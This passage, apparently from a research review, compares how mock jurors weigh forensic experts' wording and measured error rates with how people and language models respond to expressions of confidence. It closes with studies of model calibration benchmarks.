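Many forensic organisations recommend a verbal scale, a fixed list of phrases that each stand for a range of likelihood ratios. A ratio of 4.5 is modest evidence that the trace came from the defendant, but when an expert described such evidence as "weak or limited" support, some study participants became less inclined to think the defendant was the source. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect. It also appeared when the expert marked the strength of the evidence just to the right of centre on a line, but the studies didn't find it when the expert gave the number.

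Eldridge's review suggests a possible reason. Words such as "unlikely" draw attention to the chance that something is false, while "likely" draws attention to the chance that it is true, even when both describe the same probability. "Weak" may work like "unlikely". Jurors may also expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, and take anything less as a sign that the case is poor.

Garrett and colleagues conclude from the 2020 firearms experiments that cautious wording has no downside, since it can at least prevent misleading claims. The weak-evidence effect may be an exception, because a listener who takes a cautious phrase as evidence for the other side is also misinformed, though usually in the defendant's favour.

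Explaining the statistics has not solved the problem. Morrison and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which participants watched an expert testify on video that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some also heard an explanation of what the ratio meant, and 7 of 232 in that group gave the evidence exactly the weight the expert had stated, compared with 2 of 272 who heard no explanation. These counts leave out people who started from even odds, because for them correct reasoning and the prosecutor's fallacy lead to the same answer.

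### Conflicting results on format

Eldridge wrote for forensic scientists who were debating how to present evidence most accurately and often overlooked whether jurors would understand it. Many in that debate worried that statistics would overawe jurors. The studies Eldridge reviews mostly found the opposite, as did the later experiments on likelihood ratios.

The evidence on phrases is less clear. On average, people rank the phrases on a verbal scale in roughly the right order, but their interpretations overlap so much that neighbouring phrases are hard to tell apart. In one study "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong" were practically interchangeable. Some of these experiments showed participants only one phrase from the scale, which may have made the task harder than it would be in court. But a small study that gave its 14 participants the whole scale also found wide disagreement.

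Some studies found that the format of a number strongly affects how jurors weigh it. A probability of 1 in 100,000 that a match is a coincidence sounds like strong evidence against the defendant. Saying that 1 in every 100,000 people would match sounds weaker, especially if the expert adds that a city of two million adults would have about 20 such people. Both statements describe the same evidence, but the second reminds jurors that other people could be the source.

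More recently, Bali and Martire found no such effect. Participants' assessments did not differ significantly between a likelihood ratio, a match probability, a verbal phrase and a categorical conclusion. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, notes that this conflicts with earlier findings and points to a difference in method. Bali and Martire's participants read an entire expert report, while people in other studies usually read short extracts. One sentence is a small part of a long report, so the earlier effects may be real but too small to matter when people have more information.

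Listeners' prior beliefs about a method also affect how they interpret the wording. In an experiment described by Morrison and colleagues, people gave the same likelihood ratio more weight when it came from DNA than when it came from a shoeprint. They treated "extremely strong" support as stronger than "moderately strong" support when the evidence was DNA, but not when it was a shoeprint. Martin and Moore, writing for the National Institute of Justice, describe a mock-jury study of bite-mark and fingerprint testimony. Its author suspected that jurors' prior trust in fingerprints had influenced the results.

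### Cross-examination, defence experts and test scores

In American courts, the usual remedy for an overstated conclusion is cross-examination. Garrett and colleagues tested it in their second 2020 experiment, with 1,260 participants and three of the original conclusions. In some versions, the defence lawyer got the examiner to admit that there were no formal rules for declaring a match and that the two bullets had differences, which the examiner dismissed as "not meaningful". The examiner also claimed an error rate of zero and had never heard of the PCAST report. The cross-examination had no measurable effect on verdicts.

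Other experiments have found that questioning can have some effect. Pompedda and colleagues cite research in which scientifically informed questions helped people notice flaws such as a missing control group. They also cite a study of DNA evidence in which the effect of cross-examination depended on the quality of the laboratory and on whether the lawyer attacked the evidence or the expert. In the firearms experiment, participants had to work out for themselves why the admissions mattered, while the examiner kept defending the conclusion.

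In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) tested testimony from defence examiners who reached a different conclusion from the prosecution's examiner, and from research scientists who explained the limits of the method. Most participants convicted when nobody contradicted the prosecution's examiner. There were significantly fewer guilty verdicts when the defence called an expert, although the size of the effect varied with the type of testimony. Participants also rated firearms examination as less reliable, both in that case and in general.

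A fall in guilty verdicts does not necessarily mean that verdicts are more accurate. To find out whether defence experts improve jurors' judgement, researchers would need to vary the strength of the evidence and see whether the experts lower jurors' confidence mainly when the evidence is weak.

Jurors could also learn how often the examiner is right. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) gave mock trial transcripts to 1,398 people in one study and 1,420 in another. They varied what participants learned about the examiner's scores on blind tests, which are proficiency tests disguised as ordinary casework, and tested the effect of cross-examination. In a summary for a training session run by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the researchers concluded that blind testing programmes "do not prejudice jurors". That is useful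 to laboratories considering such programmes, but the scores may still not help jurors judge how much weight the evidence deserves.

### Cautious testimony in wrongful convictions

Cole and colleagues report that, in real cases, hair testimony within the FBI's limits was "just as damaging" as erroneous testimony. The error rates given earlier imply that about 55 of the 118 exoneration cases they classified involved erroneous evidence. In the other 63 or so, the examiner apparently stayed within the limits, using phrases such as "consistent with". Cautious testimony therefore contributed to more of these false convictions than testimony that exceeded the limits.

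Exaggerated wording could still have raised the risk of a false conviction, because the number of exonerations involving each kind of testimony also depends on how often examiners used it. Suppose that hair evidence links 1,000 innocent defendants to a crime. In 800 trials the examiner is cautious, and the jury convicts in 10% of them. In the other 200 the examiner exaggerates, and the jury convicts in 20%. Cautious testimony then contributes to 80 false convictions and exaggerated testimony to only 40, although exaggeration doubles the risk. Calculating the actual risks would require data on acquittals, which a registry of exonerations doesn't contain.

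Other evidence may also have decided many of these cases, and a prosecutor could undo an examiner's caution, as happened at Michael Tillman's trial.

Another explanation, suggested by the firearms experiments, is that jurors don't hear "consistent with" as cautious. To a scientist, the phrase allows that many other people could be the source. A juror may reasonably wonder why the prosecution would call an expert to say so little, and assume the expert means more.

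### A game with an AI adviser

Users of language models seem to react much more strongly to hedges. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a game in which an imaginary AI adviser called Marvin answers trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions. They read only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it contained a hedge.

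Reliance on plain statements was also nearly 90%. The players treated statements that expressed no doubt as if they were certain. The mock jurors responded similarly, convicting about as often when the examiner simply stated an identification as when the examiner added "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty".

People can reasonably take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence when a speaker hedges if unsure, but not with a model whose training has discouraged hedging.

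Several differences could explain why hedges had a large effect in the game when softened testimony had little in the mock trials. Phrases like "I'm not sure, maybe it's" express doubt openly, while "consistent with" is a technical term that doesn't mention it. Players could also compare many phrases, but each mock juror read only one conclusion. And a player who distrusted Marvin could look up the answer, while a juror had to choose between guilty and not guilty. The contrast therefore doesn't show that people generally trust a hedging expert more than a hedging machine.

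Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people could learn from experience. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had made the right decision. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would score zero. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded certain only when right and hedged only when wrong, and players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

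In two other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and reliable in the remaining 30:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered completely from Marvin's unnecessary hedges but not from the overconfident mistakes. After those mistakes, they also relied on hedged answers more often (9% of the time, compared with 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong. The mistakes seem to have made them less sure what any of Marvin's phrases meant.

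Zhou and colleagues say the players relied too much on the overconfident Marvin, because in the early rounds they accepted 81% of the answers that sounded certain when only 66% were right. But under the game's rules, an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns about a third of a point on average, so accepting every such answer was a good strategy for someone who didn't know the capitals. The players lost points mainly because they couldn't tell from the wording which answers were wrong.

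The groups were small, and 30 rounds may be too few to show a full recovery. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, which may also have removed some people whom Marvin had misled. Marvin's hedges were also far better placed than a real model's are likely to be. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that hedges based on the system's own uncertainty didn't clearly help people. The 97% figure is better read as what people can achieve when the wording is perfectly informative.

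Many real hedges are also less clear than Marvin's. When Zhou and colleagues tested phrases that fell between certainty and doubt, some participants relied on them and others didn't. A model that uses such phrases to express moderate confidence may therefore give different users quite different impressions.

### Language models as listeners

Some developers use language models to judge answers during training, so how those models respond to confident wording also matters. Pompedda and colleagues gave the firearms case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 5,600 times. It voted guilty in 9.4% of runs, while 50.4% of human participants did. Its probability estimates were much closer to theirs, averaging 62% after a flat identification compared with 69% for the humans. The main difference was that GPT-4o rarely voted to convict at such a probability.

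GPT-4o also responded to wording that had made no clear difference to people. It convicted in 12.2% of runs after an unqualified identification, 18.6% when the examiner added "ballistic certainty", and 5.9% when the examiner called the markings "consistent with" the gun. Cross-examination lowered its estimates of guilt, as did material from the PCAST report, which stated that firearms examiners' false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

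Running one model repeatedly is not like questioning many different jurors, and another model might respond differently. But developers can't assume that language models used in place of human raters will react to expressions of confidence as people do.

### Preferred answers and correct decisions

Eldridge notes that speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer to receive numbers. Yet people often misunderstand those numbers. In one study, participants had to calculate how many people in a city of 500,000 would have hair indistinguishable from a sample. Fewer than half answered correctly, even with the easiest form of testimony.

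Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a similar mismatch with AI advice. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants answered first, could then ask for advice, and could change their answer before learning whether it was right. They asked for advice on 77% of the claims. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct verdict, a step-by-step explanation, questions prompting the user to consider missing evidence, and an "alternative framing" that offered plausible but tangential context.

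Participants liked the alternative framing most, but their accuracy improved most with the step-by-step explanation and the direct verdict. The explanation also encouraged more reflection.

The study tested styles of advice rather than hedges. The direct verdict was not the favourite style, so the results don't show that people prefer confident answers. That verdict was always based on reliable evidence about the claim, so its confidence was justified. The comparison between styles is tentative because each style appeared with only five claims, and some sets of claims may have been easier to correct than others. Sabouri and colleagues call the work exploratory.

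Even so, the mismatch matters for preference training, because a rater's choice doesn't show whether the preferred answer would have led to the right decision.

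## How forensic error rates are measured

Jurors can allow for an examiner's mistakes, and users for a model's, only if someone has measured how often those mistakes happen. Fingerprint examiners testified for about a century before anyone ran a large test of their accuracy. Until then, they relied on the claim that every fingerprint is unique, and some said their method had an error rate of zero.

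### The demand for measured error rates

The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) called claims of zero error in fingerprint work "not scientifically plausible". Some examiners had argued that the method never fails when a well-trained person follows it correctly, so any mistake is the person's fault. The report replied that the method cannot be separated from the performance of the people who use it.

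Even a unique finger leaves a slightly different print each time because the pressure varies. The committee noted that nobody had compared the size of these differences with the size of the differences between people's prints. An examiner who notices a small discrepancy between two prints therefore has to judge whether they came from different fingers or from the same finger pressed with different force.

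In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set criteria for measuring forensic error rates and ruled out using casework, because examiners rarely learn whether their conclusions were correct. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, assuming that the one mistake the FBI knew of in 11 million identifications was the only one.

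DNA testing sometimes shows later whether an examiner was right. In 2002 FBI scientists retested hairs from old cases and found that 9 of the 80 pairs (11%) that examiners had called indistinguishable came from different people. But that figure is the share of matches that were wrong, which depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect, so it doesn't show how often an examiner will match hairs from two different people.

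*Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners. Some called a false match impossible, while others put the rate of false matches for pattern evidence as high as one in two. When the researchers asked for a source, 79% couldn't give one.

PCAST wanted several independent studies of each method, with realistic samples and no stake in the outcome for the people running them. It also wanted juries to hear how high the true error rate could reasonably be. If a study of $n$ independent comparisons finds no errors, the usual upper limit is

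$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When a study finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is the rate at which a study of the same size would have only a 5% chance of finding none. This limit is 3% after 100 comparisons and 26% after ten.

Many practitioners rejected the report. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, says the Attorney General declined to adopt its recommendations. He adds that the FBI called its criteria "subjectively derived" and complained that PCAST had ignored published studies that met them. Kaminar also notes an objection that such studies measure the analysts who took part rather than the discipline as a whole. Later studies confirmed that examiners differ in accuracy. But PCAST points out that doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though no average exactly fits a particular patient.

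### How a black-box study works

Fingerprint and firearms examiners reach their conclusions by judgement, so researchers can't check the method one step at a time, as they can with simple DNA samples. Instead, researchers give examiners samples and record their conclusions. These tests are called black-box studies because they ignore how the examiners reach those conclusions. PCAST maintained in an addendum that only black-box studies can establish how reliable a subjective method is.

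The first large study of fingerprint examiners was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis. A review committee had recommended it after the FBI misidentified a print in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid bombing.

The researchers began with 356 latent prints from 21 people, so they knew whose finger had made each one. They combined these with known prints to make 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they used searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people to find known prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

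Each of the 169 examiners then received about 100 pairs on a computer, in a fixed order, and could not return to earlier pairs. For each pair, the examiner first decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use, then compared it with the known print and chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. The researchers checked the answers against the true sources. They counted an identification of prints from different fingers as a false positive, and an exclusion of prints from the same finger as a false negative.

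Examiners made 6 false positives in 4,083 different-source comparisons, and five examiners made all of them. False negatives occurred in 7.5% of same-source comparisons, and 85% of examiners made at least one. Yet 65% had said they knew of no wrongful exclusion they had made since their training.

The FBI's database has since grown, so a search can return even closer look-alikes. A 2022 follow-up study found no sign that this had made false identifications more common. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that each of the study's 156 examiners received 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs, without knowing the proportions. One examiner made most of the false identifications.

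In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 examiners on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal shells left after firing. They chose guns that tend to leave poor marks and steel ammunition that takes marks badly. Many of the guns were made consecutively, which can make their marks misleadingly similar. The table also includes a 2014 study by Baldwin and colleagues, the only firearms study that PCAST considered well designed.

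| Study | Examiners | Comparisons | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 169 | About 17,000 | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2022 | 156 | 14,224 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Cartridge cases, 2014 | 218 | 3,270 | 0.94% | 0.37% |
| Bullets, 2022 | 173 | 4,320 | 0.70% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases, 2022 | 173 | 4,320 | 0.92% | 1.8% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, the percentages for the 2022 fingerprint study include latent prints that examiners judged too poor to use. Excluding those prints raises the study's false-negative rate to about 5%.

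The averages also hide large differences between examiners. In Monson and colleagues' study, about 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, while one wrongly identified 4 of 18 different-source bullets. Examiners also don't always repeat their own decisions. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

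Most participants in these studies were volunteers, who may be better than average or more confident of doing well. Of 256 firearms examiners who showed interest in Monson and colleagues' study, 173 took part. Some participants also leave comparisons unanswered. If they mostly skip the hard ones, the measured error rate will be too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses this problem.

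### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

The most heated dispute about these studies is over how to calculate the error rate. Suppose examiners make 1,000 different-source comparisons, with 5 false identifications, 595 exclusions and 400 inconclusives. The table shows the results of three methods of calculation for this example and for the 2,842 different-source bullet comparisons in Monson and colleagues' study.

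| Treatment of inconclusives | Example | Error rate in example | Error rate for bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.70% |
| Left out | 5 of 600 | 0.83% | 2.0% |
| Errors | 405 of 1,000 | 40.5% | 66% |

Monson and colleagues count inconclusives as acceptable answers. They argue that an inconclusive can't contradict the truth because it makes no claim about the source. Impact, corrosion and being stepped on can damage the marks on a bullet, and some bullets never had clear marks. An examiner who admits that the marks are insufficient avoids a guess that could incriminate someone. Adding inconclusives to false identifications would also combine them with a mistake that, unlike an inconclusive, can convict a person.

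PCAST excludes inconclusive results when it calculates error rates, because the evidence used against defendants usually consists of definite conclusions. Its extreme example is a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false identifications in 1,000 tests. The method errs in only 1% of all tests, but every definite conclusion it reaches is wrong. Published error rates for the same study can also differ depending on whether inconclusives are counted. In the 2011 fingerprint study, six false positives give a rate of 1 in 681 for all different-source comparisons and 1 in 604 for the conclusive ones. Eldridge cites the second rate, as 0.17%.

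Other researchers think that an inconclusive can be a mistake. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a test in which a few examiners called a comparison inconclusive even though the bullet came from a visibly different type of gun. About 98% of their colleagues had ruled out a match. The few examiners had missed a visible difference, and a score that ignores inconclusives would not count this as an error.

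Inconclusives can also make a test a poor guide to casework. An examiner who knows that researchers are counting mistakes may choose "inconclusive" for a pair that he would identify at work. If that happened with only 10 of the 400 inconclusives in the example, the false-positive rate in casework would be 1.5% instead of 0.5%. Nobody knows how often it happens. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* acknowledges that little is known about how much similarity examiners require in real cases.

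Some inconclusives are justified because the marks are insufficient, so counting every inconclusive as an error would be unfair. Someone then has to decide which ones were justified, and one proposal is to ask a group of examiners. Monson and colleagues object that groups often disagree, citing a study in which 13 firearms examiners were unanimous on only 7 of 20 comparisons. The majority can also be wrong. In a palm-print study, examiners made 45 identifications where the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

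Scurich and Albright would prefer that examiners rate their confidence in every judgement. Researchers could then measure how well each examiner tells same-source from different-source pairs, and how much evidence each one needs before committing to an answer. Unlike a single error rate, these measures would distinguish difficulty telling pairs apart from excessive caution.

### From an error rate to a likelihood ratio

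A false-positive rate alone doesn't tell a juror how much an identification is worth. A juror also needs to know how often examiners identify prints or bullets that really do share a source. If they identify 90% of same-source pairs and 0.5% of different-source pairs, the likelihood ratio for an identification is

$$\frac{P(\text{identification}\mid\text{same source})}{P(\text{identification}\mid\text{different source})} = \frac{0.90}{0.005} = 180$$

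If the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant is the source at 1 to 1,000, the identification raises them to 180 to 1,000, a probability of about 15%.

In such cases, about 85% of identifications would be wrong, although examiners misidentify only 0.5% of different-source pairs. People easily confuse these two percentages. The National Institute of Justice, in its account of the 2011 fingerprint study, described the 0.1% false-positive rate as one wrong answer per 1,000 identifications. The share of identifications that were wrong in that study was actually about 0.2%, and it would have changed with the number of same-source pairs the researchers included.

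*Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (Ypma, 2024) applied this calculation to the published studies. The calculation avoids much of the dispute over inconclusives because both percentages are shares of all comparisons and each possible answer gets its own ratio. For bullets, examiners identified 1,076 of 1,429 same-source pairs and 20 of 2,891 different-source pairs, which gives a ratio of about 109. (These totals are slightly higher than Monson and colleagues' because they include comparisons with no usable answer.) The ratio was 17 for handwriting, 81 for cartridge cases and 376 for fingerprints, the highest of any method Ypma examined.

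Firearms examiners in the study could choose among three kinds of inconclusive result, depending on whether the marks leaned towards agreement, towards disagreement or neither way. The kind closest to an identification had a ratio of about 1, so it had no value as evidence. The kind closest to an exclusion had a ratio of 1/10, almost as strong as the 1/12 for an exclusion itself. An examiner who reports a result of that kind only as "inconclusive" could be withholding evidence that favours the defendant.

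Ypma cites research in which both experts and the public expected a fingerprint identification to have a likelihood ratio above 100,000. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the comparisons in the studies. If researchers tested only the hardest 1% of different-source pairs, and examiners never erred on the rest, the ratio for all pairs would be 100 times higher, but still only 37,600. The studies also left out the check by a second examiner that many conclusions receive in casework.

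The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on so few errors. PCAST calculated that the false-positive rate in the 2011 study could reasonably be as high as 1 in 306, about twice the best estimate, which would halve the ratio. Another crime laboratory's study of fingerprint examiners had a best estimate of 1 in 24. PCAST noted problems with both studies that may explain some of the difference, but a juror who hears only the lower rate will give an identification far more weight than one who hears the higher rate.

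Lund and Iyer (2024) argue in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* that jurors need the test results themselves, including the number of tests and the conditions. If a witness says only that the method has been "validated", jurors can't distinguish an examiner with a long record of correct answers from one who made several mistakes in a few tests.

### Commercial proficiency tests

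Proficiency tests could show how accurate a particular witness is, which black-box studies can't do because they keep their participants anonymous. Laboratories have to give these tests to examiners regularly to keep their accreditation, and most buy them from outside vendors. In firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), the leading American vendor, examiners compare four questioned bullets or cartridge cases with samples from a known gun. The error rate is usually 1% or less.

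These scores partly reflect easy questions. In 2015 the company's president told a meeting of the National Commission on Forensic Science that "Easy tests are favored by the community". According to Scurich and Albright, he has also acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The laboratories that buy the tests have good reason to prefer ones their staff will pass, since a failure can threaten accreditation and be raised in court.

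The tests are also short, so an examiner who makes no mistakes on four different-source bullets could still have a false-positive rate as high as 53% by the formula above. Examiners cite perfect scores in court as evidence of their skill, although CTS warns that its tests don't establish error rates for the profession.

A harder test in 2023 produced very different results. None of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost all of the roughly 280 examiners excluded it. On the other three, examiners made 161 false identifications in 840 comparisons, or 19%. They called 48% inconclusive and correctly excluded 32%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the false-positive rate to 37%. CTS accepted both exclusion and inconclusive as correct answers.

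The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners investigated and ruled out a mix-up of samples. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Others had treated a lack of disagreement as agreement. One wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, so they reported the nearest definite conclusion, much as a language model guesses when a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know".

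Scurich and Albright think the association put too much blame on examiners and too little on the test. The marks varied even between bullets from the same gun. One laboratory bought two copies of the test and found clear marks in one set but not in the other, so examiners who gave different answers may have had sets that differed in difficulty. The 19% isn't an estimate of how often firearms examiners identify the wrong gun in real cases, both because of this variation and because nobody knows how the test compares with casework in difficulty. But it does show that a 1% error rate on easier tests can't be taken as the upper limit for the profession.

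One examiner who made a false identification had asked a colleague to check it, and the colleague, who knew the first conclusion, agreed. In a European study of real firearms cases, the odds that two examiners disagreed were five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. Independent checking might catch many errors, since no two examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study made the same false identification.

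### Blind tests in Houston

Even a difficult test may not measure everyday accuracy if examiners know they are taking it. People often behave differently when observed, and PCAST cites evidence that fingerprint examiners do too. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that ordinary proficiency tests also differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and route through the laboratory, which may inflate accuracy. Airport security has long avoided this problem by having testers send luggage containing weapons through a checkpoint to see whether the screeners find the weapons.

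The Houston Forensic Science Center runs similar blind tests with evidence. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how the laboratory emerged from a notorious public failure and now operates independently. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how it set up the tests in six sections, including firearms, fingerprints, toxicology and forensic biology.

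The laboratory's staff first studied how real evidence reached each section, so that test cases would arrive the same way. Its quality staff create samples whose source they know and submit them as ordinary casework. An examiner works on the case without knowing it is a test, and the quality staff compare the reported conclusion with the right answer. The laboratory runs these tests alongside the annual open tests its accreditation requires.

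CSAFE (2025) summarises results from blind fingerprint tests, probably Houston's. Examiners made no false identifications. They judged over 92% of the latent prints good enough to enter into the database software, which lists similar known prints as candidates. When the list included the right person, examiners made only two false exclusions. But for 41% of the test prints, they reported no match even though the source was in the database.

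Since examiners rarely rejected the right candidate when they saw it, most of these misses must have occurred because the search software left the right person off the list. The blind test could reveal this because it measured the whole process, from the arrival of the evidence to the report. A black-box study gives the examiner both prints, so it skips the search.

These results come from one laboratory and may not apply to others, especially since a laboratory that volunteers for blind testing may be unusually careful. CSAFE also recommends that future tests include a fuller range of images to resemble real casework more closely.

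### Practitioners' objections

Blind tests take a lot of staff time because someone has to invent a convincing case and an examiner has to work on it instead of a real one. *How do latent print examiners perceive blind proficiency testing?* (2022) reports a survey in which many fingerprint examiners complained about the logistics and the demands on limited time and resources. Many also thought that blind tests would be more accurate and less biased, and would strengthen their testimony. Examiners in laboratories that already used blind tests valued them considerably more than other examiners did. They may have come to value the tests by using them, or laboratories whose staff already favored the tests may have been the first to adopt them.

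Blind studies are harder to run across many laboratories. Monson and colleagues had to tell participants about their study to get informed consent. They also feared that test bullets might get mixed up with evidence from real crimes. PCAST accepted in 2016 that it was too early to require blind proficiency tests, but hoped that large laboratories would widely use them within five years.

Practitioners also object that black-box studies leave out parts of casework that reduce errors. Monson and colleagues asked participants not to use their laboratories' usual quality checks, and several examiners said they found it hard to exclude a gun they couldn't test-fire themselves. The researchers also chose unusually difficult samples, and they conclude that their error rates may therefore be an upper limit for casework.

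That is plausible for the samples, but other differences could make errors more common in casework. In casework an examiner may know that the police already suspect someone, and some request forms include the instruction "match these bullets to this gun". Participants in a black-box study face no such pressure. Nobody can tell which differences matter more without blind tests in many laboratories. In the meantime, PCAST wants examiners who cite an open proficiency test to tell the jury that they knew they were being tested.

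## How the reliability of models' stated confidence is tested

Language models are in some ways easier to test than forensic examiners, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions in a day without needing consent. But an examiner picks a conclusion from a short list, while a model can word an answer in countless ways, so the researcher first has to decide what counts as the model's confidence.

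### How a calibration test works

For *ConfidenceBench*, one of the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions fall into four groups of 50: physical puzzles, calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, single words from well-known books, and facts that are almost impossible to know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen commercial models answered every question three times, each time choosing one of four options and giving a probability from 0 to 100.

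The researchers then calculated each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right and states a probability $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A lower Brier score is better. The first term is zero only when the stated probability equals the real one, so a model can't improve its score by exaggerating or understating its confidence. The second term depends on how much the model knows, so ranking models by Brier score partly ranks them by knowledge. For example, a model that is right 83% of the time and always states 83% scores 0.14, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

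Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Always guessing at random and stating 25% would score about 0.19, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, but would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time. *ConfidenceBench* also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this at the top of the ranking is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, matched the leader's Brier score to three decimal places.

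*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" differently, to mean that a model is more confident in the answers it gets right than in those it gets wrong, whether or not the percentages are accurate. A model can do this well and still be badly overconfident.

### Results from 2026

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with its results. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, but by 1 September it had solved nine (10.3%). Its estimates would still have helped a mathematician decide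 which problems to try first, because it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

The model had chosen these problems because it rated them highly, so the result doesn't show how the model would judge its chances on conjectures in general. It might have underestimated its chances on some that it left out. Several of the nine solutions also shared a method, which makes the comparison between high and low ratings less certain.

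*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that on another task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, the closely related GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points in July. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. In the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. The models in that test usually gave ratings of 90 to 100%, but they were right far less often than those ratings implied.

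The two leaders on *ConfidenceBench* also did poorly on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for which models state both an answer and a confidence. According to Scale AI's figures from February 2026, given in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46%. This calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECE.

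How the organisers chose questions may explain part of the difference. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models had got it wrong. Among questions that look easy, this filter keeps only those that mislead models. The exam therefore collects questions on which models make confident mistakes, and newer models may repeat some of those mistakes.

These results suggest that a model's calibration score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

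### Scores that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it should, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Scores range from -100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the score and declining carries no penalty, so a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

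When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. On the company's autumn 2026 leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has 54, Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Scores rose even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads although it answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1. Fable is right on 68% of the questions, so its score of 46 implies that it is wrong on about 22%. Of the questions Carbon doesn't get right, it answers only 11% wrongly. Together with its score, this implies that Carbon is right on about 59% of all questions, is wrong on about 5%, and gives no full answer to the rest.

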